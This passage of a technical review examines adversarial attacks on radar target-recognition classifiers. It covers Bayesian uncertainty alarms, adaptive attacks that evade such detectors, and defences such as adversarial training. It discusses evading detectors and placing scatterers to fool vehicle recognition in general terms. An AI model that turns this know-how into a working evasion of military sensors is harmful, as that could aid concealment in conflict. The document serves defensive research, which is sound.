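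The detector flags images whose uncertainty is above the threshold θ, so raising θ flags fewer images and lowers both rates. Ye and colleagues mistakenly write that raising θ makes the detector more sensitive and increases both rates. The mistake is confined to that sentence, and their procedure for choosing θ works correctly.

The user first chooses a tolerable false alarm rate, such as 10%. The procedure then tries the uncertainty value of each of 50 clean and 50 attacked images as the threshold. It keeps the one that detects the most attacks without exceeding the chosen rate.

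A defender could choose θ without ever having seen an attack. Lowering θ can only increase the number of detected attacks, so the best choice is the lowest θ that keeps false alarms within the limit, which can be found from the clean images.

Fifty clean images are too few to set the threshold precisely. With a tolerated false alarm rate of 10%, the procedure picks a threshold that five of the 50 exceed. If the clean images are a random sample, the false alarm rate on new images from the same source would average about 12%, and in nine cases out of ten it would lie between roughly 5% and 20%. This problem doesn't affect the published detection rates, because they are points on the full curves, but it would affect a user who followed the procedure. Using several hundred clean images, which are easy to collect, would fix it.

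### Attacked images that still got the right name

The detection rates are for attacked images, some of which the networks may still have classified correctly. The three networks correctly classified 38 to 48% of attacked images with one scatterer and 8 to 17% with three. In their 2023 attack paper, Ye and colleagues calculated success rates only on images that the classifiers had identified correctly before the attack. The 2024 paper doesn't mention filtering images this way or removing failed attacks. If its 500 attacked images resemble those used to measure accuracy, the networks still classified 190 to 240 of them correctly in the one-scatterer tests.

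This leaves open how many of the errors the alarm catches. With one scatterer, for example, AConvNet would name about 238 of the 500 attacked images correctly and 262 wrongly. If the detection rate was 66%, the lowest in the nine tests, 330 images raised an alarm. Those could include anywhere from 92 of the errors (35%), if every correctly named image was also flagged, to all 262. The true number is probably well inside this range, but the published figures don't narrow it.

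With three scatterers, the uncertainty is much smaller. AConvNet misclassifies about 460 of the 500 images. At a detection rate of 66%, the alarm misses 170 attacked images, so at most 170 errors go undetected. At 86%, at most 70 do.

This is the paper's best evidence that an uncertainty measure can be useful, but averaging over sampled weights doesn't seem to have made the Bayesian network harder to fool. With three scatterers, OTSA fooled the Bayesian AConvNet about as often as SMGAA fooled an ordinary one.

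Some false alarms may also be useful. AConvNet misclassifies 2.7% of clean images, or about 14 out of 500. Ideally, the runs would disagree on those images, and the alarms would alert an analyst to mistakes that no attack caused. The detection test counts every such alarm as a detector error.

### How the attacks were computed

OTSA follows the gradient of a classifier's loss, but a Bayesian network has a different gradient for each set of sampled weights. Ye and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this. They may have averaged the gradient over many runs, used the gradient from a single run, or computed the scatterers on an ordinary network with the same layers.

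The accuracy figures suggest that the attack was computed on the Bayesian networks or closely related ones. SMGAA scatterers lost most of their effect when Peng and colleagues applied them to a different network design, so an attack computed on an unrelated network is unlikely to have cut AConvNet's accuracy to 8%.

The way the scatterers are computed affects detection as well as accuracy. Scatterers fitted to one set of weights will fool some of the sampled networks more thoroughly than others, and this disagreement triggers the alarm. Scatterers computed on the average of many runs have to work against most of the sampled networks at once, which should leave less disagreement. If the 2024 experiments used single runs or an ordinary network, they may have made detection look easier than it would be against an attacker who averages many runs.

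OTSA's search stops when the correct type's probability is low enough, and this rule could have a similar effect. Very different results can satisfy it. In the two-type example, every run might give the correct type 10%, which makes mutual information zero. Or nine runs in ten might give it 1% and the tenth 99%, which makes the average about 11% and mutual information 0.29 nats. The search treats these results as nearly equal because it uses only the correct type's probability.

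An attacker who knew about the alarm could search directly for images that fool the classifier while keeping its uncertainty low, but Ye and colleagues report no such attack. Their detection rates therefore apply to an attacker who knows the classifier but ignores the alarm. Outside radar, *Attacking Bayes* (2024) and *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) examine how well Bayesian networks resist attacks aimed at them.

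### Alarms when attacks are rare

Half the images in each test were attacked. An operational system would normally receive a much smaller share of attacked images, so more of its alarms would be false, as a proportion, even if the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

Suppose a system classifies 10,000 vehicle images, 10 of them attacked. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the 9,990 clean images produce about 999 false alarms, while the 10 attacked images produce 7 to 9 correct alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged images would therefore be attacked. The following table gives the result for other shares of attacked images, using the same rates.

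| Attacked images in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7–9 | 999 | 0.7–0.9% |
| 100 | 66–86 | 990 | 6–8% |
| 1,000 | 660–860 | 900 | 42–49% |
| 5,000 | 3,300–4,300 | 500 | 87–90% |

An alarm always multiplies the odds of an attack by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, here a factor of about 7 to 9. When attacks are very rare, an attack is still unlikely after an alarm. Allowing a 20% false alarm rate lowers the factor to between 4 and 5. With 10 attacked images in 10,000, the analyst would face 1,998 false alarms to catch perhaps one more attack.

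In that example, true alarms would equal false ones only if the false alarm rate were below 0.1%. The 2024 tests used too few clean images to measure whether the classifier would still detect a useful share of attacks at that rate. With 500 clean images, a single false alarm is a rate of 0.2%. Even the whole MSTAR test set of 2,425 images would produce only two or three false alarms at 0.1%, too few for a reliable estimate.

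The calculation is less damaging if the alarm covers only a few images. A commander might care about uncertainty only when the classifier reports a tank at a sensitive site, and an analyst can easily check 20 such images. The detector could also rank images by uncertainty, so the analyst can start with the most suspicious and stop when time runs out. Attacks may also be unevenly spread, so the table's lower rows may be closer to the truth in a region where an opponent is known to put reflectors on vehicles.

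But the false alarm rate is probably higher in the field than on MSTAR. MSTAR's clean test images closely resemble its training images, so the sampled networks should mostly agree on them. Like an attacked image, an unaltered image of a vehicle in a new setting is outside the training data, so by the paper's reasoning its uncertainty should rise too. Shaya found that accuracy dropped sharply on new, cluttered scenes, which suggests how unfamiliar ordinary images can be. High mutual information means that an image is unlike what the network has learned, and an attack is only one possible cause.

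A simple test of this would be to train a Bayesian network on some of the scenes in ATRNet-STAR, set the threshold on clean images from those scenes, and count how many clean images from the other scenes raise an alarm. If most of these images did, the detector would be useful for warning about unfamiliar scenes but nearly useless for identifying attacks in them.

### Pointing to the scatterers

Ye and colleagues add a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influence the classification, because an alarm alone doesn't show the analyst where to look. They reason that a few scatterers can change the label only if they occupy pixels with a large influence.

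The map comes from guided backpropagation. This method works backward from the network's output to its input, as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but passes on only positive values. What reaches the input marks pixels where a brighter value would support the network's answer. Since a Bayesian network gives a different map in each run, Ye and colleagues calculate the average map S and the standard deviation σ for each pixel, and combine them:

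Ŝ = S / (1 + σ)

A pixel scores high if its average influence is high and varies little between runs. The program displays only the k pixels with the highest scores. The method suits only scatterer attacks, because noise attacks such as PGD spread their changes across the whole image instead of concentrating them in one spot.

The measure of success is recall, the share of added scatterers that the map identifies. The table gives the range of recall across the three networks. Its last column is a calculated comparison, explained below.

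| Pixels highlighted | One scatterer | Two scatterers | Three scatterers | Random pixels on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55–74% | 34–51% | 24–36% | 13% |
| 50 | 81–91% | 64–78% | 55–67% | 51% |
| 100 | 89–94% | 77–86% | 69–80% | 78% |

With 100 pixels, recall ranges from 69% to 94%. The abstract's "over 90%" is the best case, for a single scatterer on the two larger networks.

Ye and colleagues don't define how close a highlighted pixel must be to a scatterer to count as identifying it, and the results depend heavily on that distance. OTSA puts its scatterers on the vehicle, which covers about 650 pixels. Suppose a program highlighted 100 of those pixels at random. If a hit had to land on the exact pixel at the scatterer's centre, the program would find 15% of the scatterers, far below the published figures. If any of the eight neighbouring pixels also counted, it would find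 about 78% (last column), which is as good as the saliency map with three scatterers.

Real maps tend to highlight pixels in clusters, which would lower the figure for chance hits, so the figure used here is a little too high. Even so, the comparison makes the results for 10 pixels the most convincing, because they are well above chance under either rule. Ye and colleagues recommend highlighting at least 50 pixels, but highlighting more pixels raises recall partly by covering more of the vehicle.

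Recall also doesn't measure how many highlighted pixels are unrelated to an attack. Precision, the share of highlighted pixels that lie on a scatterer, would measure this, but the paper doesn't report it. An SMGAA scatterer puts nearly all its energy into about 50 pixels. If OTSA's scatterers are a similar size and the attack uses only one, at least half of 100 highlighted pixels must lie elsewhere, and the share could be far higher. The analyst sees the highlighted pixels on a vehicle that has its own bright corners and edges, and doesn't know how many scatterers to look for.

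The program always highlights the top k pixels, even on a clean image, so each of the 999 false alarms in the earlier example would come with a map of 100 highlighted pixels. The paper tests the maps only on attacked images. It would be useful to also show radar analysts a mix of maps from attacked and falsely flagged images and ask them to tell the two apart. If they couldn't, the maps might do harm by making false alarms look more credible than they are.

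### Related work before and since

Ye and colleagues (2024) say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to use Bayesian neural networks to detect adversarial attacks on SAR target recognition. The claim is limited to detection, because Bayesian classifiers for radar images already existed. Dera, Rasool and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-SAR Net*, had built one that carries a mean and a covariance through the network, so that it produces an uncertainty with each answer. They tested it on two other SAR datasets, Flevoland and Oberpfaffenhofen. At the larger perturbation levels, it was about 10% more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. That result measures how often the classifier still labels perturbed images correctly, while the 2024 paper aims to flag attacked images.

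*Uncertainty-informed SAR image classification with Bayesian neural networks* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), published by the optics society SPIE in June 2024, summarises the approach behind the 2024 detector. Its abstract refers readers to another paper for the details of the method and the experiments. It adds no further evidence, so citing it as separate confirmation would be a mistake.

Later work on MSTAR has used uncertainty for a different purpose, to decide how much weight each network gets in a combined prediction. *Entropy-Based Bayesian Model Averaging for Enhancing Classification Resilience Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Oveis, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) combines four ordinary networks (MobileNet, VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121). For each image, each network gets a weight proportional to exp(−Hₖ), where Hₖ is the entropy of its prediction. With ten vehicle types,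 a network that puts all its probability on one type gets ten times the weight of a network that spreads it evenly. The final answer is the weighted average of the four predictions. Despite the method's name, each network has fixed parameters, and its weight depends on how confident it is about that image, not on how well it explains the training data.

Oveis and colleagues attacked the system with FGSM, which at ε = 0.02 reduced the accuracy of a simple network from 97% to 46%. The system was more accurate than that network and than each of its own four networks at every noise level they tried. But they computed the noise on the simple network, which isn't part of the system, so the experiment tests resistance to transferred attacks. The system's accuracy against an attacker who knows its four networks is unknown.

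Giving confident networks more weight can also cause errors. Suppose there are two types, and three networks give the correct one a probability of 70%, while a fourth, completely fooled by the attack, gives it 1%. A plain average gives the correct type 53%, so the label is right. Entropy weighting gives the fourth network more influence and lowers the figure to 45%, so the label is wrong. The mutual information of the four predictions is about 0.22 nats, which might have triggered an alarm, but the method of Oveis and colleagues uses the disagreement to choose a label and does not report it.

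Other recent work also concentrates on the label. In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a survey of the field, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) define robustness as stable performance under disturbances, including adversarial perturbations and jamming. Outside the radar literature, researchers are still developing detectors. *USAD* (2026) combines uncertainty with statistical tests and reports results for several noise attacks. Its detection rate against BIM, an iterated form of FGSM, was 0.20 at the smallest perturbation budget and 0.96 at three times that budget. An attacker who can succeed with a smaller change may thus be harder to detect, but nobody seems to have measured this for scatterers of different brightness.

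As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2024 radar detector, or a test of it against SAIPAS or any other attack that works from many angles. Ye has since worked on a different defence. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) train radar classifiers on attacked images and then shrink them to fit small processors, such as those on satellites. They cite the group's earlier attack papers but not the Bayesian detector. Its computing demands may be one reason, though they don't discuss this. A classifier that has to run T times on every image is poorly suited to low-power hardware.

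## Bayesian networks under attacks aimed at them

Ye and colleagues report no test of their radar alarm against an attacker trying to evade it. Researchers outside radar have disagreed since 2017 about how well Bayesian networks resist such attackers. Their experiments used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small colour photographs, and pictures of cats and dogs. These results can't establish a success rate for radar, although the networks and uncertainty measures are much the same.

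### A proof for ideal networks

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) proves that a classifier has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. Its answer must stay the same under every change that preserves the true label, such as shifting a digit sideways. It must also become uncertain about any image that is far from everything it has learned.

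Their definition of an adversarial example is narrower than the usual one, because the classifier must mislabel the altered image with high confidence. A classifier that gives a wrong label but reports high uncertainty counts as safe, so the theorem covers the classifier's uncertainty as well as its labels.

The proof covers the case of two classes, where a prediction is confident if it gives one class a probability above 90%. It assumes that the averaged prediction gives the correct class a probability of 1 for every training image and every harmless variation of it. The prediction changes continuously with the image, so each of these images has a small neighbourhood in which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside all the neighbourhoods, the second condition requires the mutual information to exceed 0.33 nats, the entropy of a 90/10 prediction. The entropy of the averaged prediction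 is at least as large as the mutual information, so the prediction there cannot be confident. An altered image therefore gets the right label if it lies in one of the neighbourhoods, and a prediction that is not confident if it lies outside them.

The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith point out that they haven't proved such a network exists. The first condition keeps the result from being trivial, since a classifier unsure about everything except its training images would be safe but useless.

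Practical networks meet neither condition. The first fails because nobody can list every harmless change to a real image, let alone build a network that ignores them all. For example, turning a vehicle by a few degrees rearranges its radar image without changing its class. Gal and Smith regard the second condition as the main difficulty, because the usual approximations don't raise the uncertainty fast enough as inputs move away from the training data.

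To get closer to the ideal, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that samples weights from the posterior instead of fitting a simpler distribution to it. They trained a network on 5,000 artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4, generated so that they could calculate how probable each image was. The network's mutual information rose as images became less probable, as the theory requires.

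An attack with momentum and a budget of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changed the HMC network's label for 14% of the images. Random noise of the same size changed 10%. On an ordinary network, the attack changed 52%. With a budget of 0.2, it changed 32% on the HMC network and 97% on the ordinary one. Each gradient used against the HMC network came from a single set of sampled weights, which made the search noisy. A better attack would probably have changed more labels.

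### Gradients that cancel

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) considers attacks such as FGSM and PGD, which use the gradient of the loss to choose how to change an image. If that gradient averages to zero over the posterior, it gives these attacks no direction in which to change the image.

Suppose that a network classifies two-pixel images and that the second pixel is black in every training image. Training then determines how the network responds to the first pixel but not how it responds to the second. In one trained network, the output may rise steeply as the second pixel brightens, so an attacker can change the output a lot by brightening that pixel slightly. But another network fits the training images equally well, and its output falls just as steeply. If the prior doesn't favour either network, both have the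 same posterior probability, and their slopes cancel when a Bayesian network averages their outputs.

The theorem extends this to real images by assuming that they lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. With unlimited training data and a large enough network, training reduces the loss to zero everywhere on the surface. The loss then has no slope along the surface, so any slope that remains must point away from it. For each set of weights with such a slope, Carbone and colleagues construct another set that gives the same answers on the surface and has the opposite slope. Averaged over the posterior P(w | D), the gradient is therefore

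⟨∇L(x, w)⟩ = 0

at almost every point x on the surface.

Real networks and their training sets are finite. The theorem also requires an uninformative prior, complete training and the true posterior, whereas practical networks often use bell-shaped priors and variational inference. Carbone and colleagues expect much of the protection to remain when these conditions are not fully met, but acknowledge having no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to meeting them.

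If the gradient cancels perfectly at the starting image, attacks that depend on that gradient fail, but the network may still mislabel some other image nearby. If the cancellation is imperfect, a tiny remaining gradient can be as useful to FGSM as a large one, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign.

Carbone and colleagues therefore tested the attacks on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which contains clothing pictures in the same format. On 500 digits with a budget of 0.1, their HMC network was right 96% of the time under FGSM and 97% under PGD, about the same as on clean images. Random changes of the same size reduced accuracy to 85%. They took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished as predicted, but gradient attacks may also do less harm than random noise because the attacks aren't working.

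### Which uncertainty to measure

In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal compare uncertainty measures for detecting adversarial images. They argue for mutual information because entropy would also flag clean images that are ambiguous, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7.

They tested mutual information and entropy on photographs of cats and dogs, using ResNet-50, a large network, adapted to the task. For the random runs they used dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units each time and approximates a Bayesian network with little computation. Each measure was used to separate attacked photographs from clean ones and from ones with random noise. Against an iterated form of FGSM limited to changes of 5 grey levels, mutual information had an area under the curve of 0.73 and entropy had 0.07, where guessing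 scores 0.5.

A score that far below 0.5 means entropy separates the images very well in the wrong direction, because the network was more certain about attacked photographs than about clean ones. Dropout didn't prevent errors either, as the attack changed 90% of the labels with dropout on and 76% with it off.

Smith and Gal also point out a limit of mutual information, their preferred measure. If an attack raises the probability of the wrong class to 99% in a two-class problem, the entropy falls to 0.056 nats, and mutual information can't be higher than the entropy. An attacker who doesn't know about the alarm may therefore avoid triggering it just by making the classifier confident enough in the wrong class.

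They also warn about approximations that take little computation. Using a second network that compresses each digit to two numbers, they drew a map of possible images and marked the dropout network's uncertainty at each point. The uncertainty should be high everywhere far from the training digits, but the map had holes where the network was confident about meaningless scribbles. They attribute these holes to the narrowness of variational approximations, since dropout explores only the area around one good set of weights.

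Gal and Smith found no such holes with HMC. They also found that combining several dropout networks, each trained from a different starting point, filled some of the holes. In a further test on cats and dogs, combining five networks raised the area under the curve from 0.63 to 0.77.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

By then, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had tested ten detectors from seven papers, including one based on dropout. They considered three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the type of detector but not its parameters.

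An attacker of the second kind can make an adaptive attack, which searches for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts as clean. Success depends heavily on how the attacker combines these two goals into an objective for the search, because a search with a badly chosen objective can stall even when suitable images exist.

All ten detectors failed against attacks aimed at them. Five made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two had a real effect only on simple images.

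The dropout detector, which Feinman and colleagues had proposed earlier that year, did best. It measures how much the predictions vary between runs. Smith and Gal later showed that this variance is approximately proportional to mutual information, so the detector is closely related to the radar alarm. When attackers were unaware of the detector, it caught 75% of strong attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

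The detector still caught 60% of the altered images in the first adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner traced this weak result to how they had defined the attack's objective. When they looked for changes that fooled many random versions of the network at once, 98% of the attacks succeeded. The detector would have seemed fairly resistant to an informed attacker if they had stopped after the first attempt.

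The detector did force the attacker to change the images more. On MNIST, the average size of the change, measured as the length of the vector d, rose from 2.05 to 3.68. The typical change per pixel rose from 7% to 13% of the brightness range, which a person might begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the change had to be five times larger but stayed invisible, at about 2% per pixel. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defences they hadn't completely broken, and considered randomisation the most promising direction for later work.

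### Faults in the favourable experiments

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues examined the published code behind several claims of Bayesian robustness, including those of Carbone and colleagues and of Smith and Gal. They found programming errors that had weakened the attacks or inflated the detectors' measured performance.

All the code they examined had one error in common. The classifier had already converted its raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and the attack software then applied softmax again. With ten classes, this turns a prediction of 100% into one of 23%. The attack then works with a distorted and much flatter loss.

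The code of Carbone and colleagues also had a numerical problem. The raw scores were so large that the computer calculated a gradient of exactly zero for many images, and the attack failed on these images even where a small change would have altered the label. The theorem also predicted vanishing gradients, so the fault was easy to mistake for confirmation of the theorem.

Feng and colleagues corrected the code and ran the attacks again. The table gives the accuracy under attack on MNIST.

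| Network | Attack | Originally reported, budget 0.1 | After correction, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Some of the fall comes from the larger budget, which allows changes three times as large, but the table can't show how much. However, Feng and colleagues also tried smaller budgets on networks they trained themselves, and found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary ones. They dispute that the experiments showed the theorem holding in real networks, but they don't dispute the theorem itself, which is about ideal ones.

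The errors in the cats-and-dogs experiment concerned detection. Smith and Gal included photographs with random noise among the images that should not raise an alarm. A mistake in the code removed most of the content of these photographs, which left them nearly identical and gave them very low uncertainty. Passing them counted as correct, even though they hardly resembled photographs. The network also adjusted itself to each batch of images, and the attacked images were in separate batches, which may have made them easier to detect.

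Once these faults were fixed, the alarm did no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy. Ye and colleagues had relied on this experiment when they chose mutual information for radar. The experiment's errors don't affect their own detection rates, which come from separate tests, but their choice of mutual information has lost its main experimental support.

### Better inference, same failures

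Feng and colleagues then tested four ways of building a Bayesian network: HMC, dropout, ordinary variational inference, and function-space variational inference, a newer method that works with distributions over the network's outputs. The attacker knew the whole model and could draw samples from it. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion MNIST and 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10.

Averaging over the posterior did not make the predicted labels more reliable under PGD. The attack reduced all four Bayesian networks to about 0.6% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary network of the same design. On Fashion MNIST, the Bayesian networks kept 5 to 7% accuracy and the ordinary network kept 8%.

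The detection test used PGD+, an attack that seeks both a wrong label and low uncertainty. It mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, discarded the most uncertain first, and recorded the accuracy on the rest. The score is this accuracy averaged over all discard rates. Random discarding would score 50. If the classifier is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, a detector that discards all the attacked images first scores about 85, and one that discards all the clean images first scores about 15. The paper gives these limits as 87.5 and 12.5, but those figures treat the curve of accuracy against discard rate as a straight line.

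| Method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63 | 60 | 41 | not tested |
| Dropout | 25 | 27 | 29 | 20 |
| Variational inference | 35 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Function-space variational inference | 39 | 18 | 24 | 20 |

Only HMC on MNIST scored above 50. In all the other cases, the alarm flagged clean images more readily than attacked ones. A defender could respond by flagging images with suspiciously low uncertainty, but an informed attacker would then aim for an ordinary level of uncertainty.

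Plain PGD, which targets only the label, had much the same effect as PGD+ in most cases. This fits the limit that Smith and Gal described, since a strong attack on the label produces confident errors. The single-step FGSM was too weak to produce such errors. The four methods scored between 75 and 89 against it on MNIST, so an alarm tested only against FGSM would have looked excellent.

These alarms used entropy, which measures total uncertainty, whereas the radar alarm uses mutual information, which measures only the epistemic part. Feng and colleagues reasonably chose entropy because they had seen no benefit from separating out that part, but their table therefore doesn't directly test the radar alarm's measure.

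They also altered images from outside the known classes, such as clothing shown to a network trained on digits. Before the attack, all four methods were much more uncertain about the clothing than about the digits, and scored about 84. Afterwards HMC scored 47 and the others 15 to 20, so most of the networks rejected real digits and accepted the clothing. The radar equivalent would be a vehicle of an unknown type, altered so that the classifier confidently identifies it as a known one.

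### Why the runs can be wrong together

The two-pixel example also shows how a Bayesian network can fail without its runs disagreeing. Suppose the second pixel is no longer always black in the training images but happens to be slightly brighter in those of class A. Every network that fits the data well now gives A a higher probability when that pixel is brighter. Networks with the opposite slope fit worse and lose most of their posterior probability, so the slopes no longer cancel. If an attacker brightens that pixel in an image of class B, all the runs move toward A and their mutual information stays low.

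MSTAR contains clues of this sort, such as the patch of grass around each vehicle type. Sampling more weights doesn't help, because every sample comes from a posterior based on the same images. Exact inference doesn't help either, because it would represent the shared mistake more faithfully. This is probably one reason HMC kept some ability to detect attacks on MNIST but lost nearly all its accuracy.

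Attacks that transfer between networks are direct evidence that the networks share errors. Carlini and Wagner trained two dropout networks on different parts of MNIST and computed attacks on one. The altered digits fooled the other network and its detector 90% of the time, and 98% when the changes were 15% larger. Networks sampled from a single posterior should share at least as many errors.

### The defence of Bayesian methods since

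Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, extended the 2020 work and reported that Bayesian networks also resist attacks that use no gradients. These attacks are a useful check because a faulty gradient can't weaken them, but they often search less efficiently, so resisting one is weaker evidence of robustness than resisting a correctly computed PGD attack. The paper came out before *Attacking Bayes*, whose criticisms seem to have received no direct reply.

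Defenders of Bayesian networks can still argue that the approximations are at fault. Smith and Gal never claimed that dropout alone was a convincing defence, and they called for better inference. The accuracy figures don't support this argument, but the detection scores give it some support, as HMC beat the less computationally demanding methods on both datasets where Feng and colleagues tried it. They ran HMC only on a network of about 100,000 weights and leave open how larger networks would behave.

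Two papers from 2025 start from this criticism or add to it. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) models the attacker in the calculation instead of relying on the averaging alone. It either trains Bayesian networks against simulated attacks or tries to undo the attack before classifying the input. Its tests include PGD+.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* targets the uncertainty estimates of a very small network trained on MNIST digits. Without an attack, the network was less certain about letters from the notMNIST dataset than about digits. An attack of length 0.5 nearly erased that difference. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this is a typical change of only 2% per pixel. Making the network uncertain about clean digits was easier than making it confident about letters. This suggests that an attacker could also defeat an uncertainty alarm by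 setting it off so often that the analyst stops checking.

### How far this applies to radar

The attack in the 2024 radar tests raised the uncertainty of most altered images, while PGD lowered it for digits. This is possibly because the radar attack stops searching once the correct type's probability is low enough, while PGD uses its full number of steps and keeps pushing toward a confident error. The radar attack resembles FGSM in this respect, and the alarms for digits also worked against FGSM. Ye and colleagues don't report how their detection rate changes when the search continues past that point.

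However, an adaptive attack could succeed less often on radar images than on digits, even against the same kind of network, because a radar attacker has less freedom to change the image. A scatterer attack is far more restricted than PGD+, which could change every pixel of a digit by up to 30% of the brightness range. Carlini and Wagner needed larger changes to get past the dropout detector, and someone placing reflectors may not be able to make them.

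HMC might be practical for a radar classifier, though it isn't for most modern networks. Carbone and colleagues ran it on a network with 1.8 million weights, about five times as many as AConvNet has. An attack aimed at both the label and the alarm could be used to compare an HMC version of AConvNet with the variational one. This would show whether better inference makes the runs disagree more often or whether they all make the same mistakes.

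## Adversarial training and other defences tested on radar images

Most published defences for radar classifiers are designed to keep the label correct rather than to raise an alarm. If one fails, the user gets a wrong label and no warning.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training computes attacks while the network is still learning and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. Wickramasinghe and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

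min over θ of E[ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights and E is the average over the training images. In the inner part, the attacker searches for the highest loss, and in the outer part, the defender chooses weights that keep that loss low. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a real network, so the program takes a few steps of PGD on each image, updates the weights, and then computes new attacks against the updated network.

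Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per image takes about eleven times as much computation as standard training, but the trained network runs at normal speed, unlike a Bayesian one.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues used adversarial training on three networks, with a budget of 8 grey levels, using MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship, a set of ship images. They then attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD at the same budget.

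| Network | MSTAR, clean | MSTAR, under PGD | Ships, clean | Ships, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% | 54.5% | 42.4% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% | 45.0% | 39.0% |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% | 52.1% | 41.8% |

They report no results for ordinarily trained versions, so the exact gain is unknown. It must be large on MSTAR, because noise of about 7 grey levels left five of six ordinary networks with 1% accuracy or less in Du and colleagues' experiments. The ship results are poor even without an attack, probably because the five ship types had only 500 training images in total.

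The defence also works when the network is compressed. A version of AlexNet 18 times smaller still scored 73.1% under PGD on MSTAR. But these tests use only PGD, the same attack the networks trained on. The paper doesn't test the defence against OTSA, Ye's own scatterer attack.

### Noise training doesn't stop scatterers

Peng and colleagues had already tested whether training on one kind of attack protects against another. They trained one AConvNet on images with three added scatterers and another on images with PGD noise of up to 4 grey levels. To save time, they searched for the training scatterers using one random start and 20 rounds instead of 100 starts and up to 90 rounds. The table gives the accuracy of each network.

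| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Each kind of training protected well against the attack it used and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Training on noise gave almost no protection against scatterers, and training on scatterers made the network much more vulnerable to noise. One possible reason is that a network which learns to discount a few very bright pixels has to rely more on faint detail elsewhere, which PGD changes. Peng and colleagues don't test this explanation.

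The three scatterer rows are the most relevant to reflectors on real vehicles. They suggest that the 75 to 84% accuracy of the PGD-trained networks above is a poor guide to how those networks would handle a reflector.

Scatterer training also lowered the network's confidence in its remaining errors. With three scatterers, the average probability it assigned to the wrong type fell from 91.0% to 80.7%. This is a small step toward a useful warning. Designing such a warning would also require knowing how confident the network is about clean images, which Peng and colleagues don't report.

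The obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of attack. In *FACTUAL*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet50 on three versions of each MSTAR training image: one clean, one with PGD noise of up to 8 grey levels, and one with three OTSA scatterers. They first used supervised contrastive learning, which trains the network to produce similar internal features for all images of the same vehicle type, attacked or not, and different features for different types. They then added a simple classifier on top and trained the whole network on the same images.

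Accuracy was 99.7% on clean images and 94.4% on attacked ones, compared with 99.6% and 44.5% for an ordinary ResNet50. On PGD images alone, it was 89.6%. If PGD images and scatterer images each made up half of the attacked set, accuracy on the scatterer images must have been about 99%, far above the 46.3% that Peng and colleagues obtained.

That result looks too good, probably because the scatterer attack, which ran for just ten rounds, was weak. Three OTSA scatterers left the Bayesian networks of Ye and colleagues with 8 to 17% accuracy. If they had done as much damage here, the ordinary ResNet50 could have averaged 44.5% only by classifying more than 70% of the PGD-attacked images correctly, which is implausible at 8 grey levels. *FACTUAL* is good evidence that one network can learn to resist both kinds of attack, but weak evidence about how well it would resist a thorough search for scatterers.

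Wang and colleagues also compare their method with earlier ones, using figures from a 2021 paper that tested a smaller network. In that paper, standard adversarial training scored 60.47% on both clean and attacked images. Peng and colleagues lost only 1.6 points of clean accuracy with the same basic method, so the loss seems to depend heavily on how the training is set up.

### Smoothing and compression

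Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to each of many copies of an image, classifies the copies, and takes a majority vote. Adversarial patterns often work only if their pixel values stay almost unchanged, so noise can stop them from working. When Peng and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range, the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 99.8% to 19.3%, but the noise did not weaken an attack that used a single scatterer.

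Smoothing is popular partly because it comes with a guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If the noisy copies get the winning label with probability p, no change shorter than

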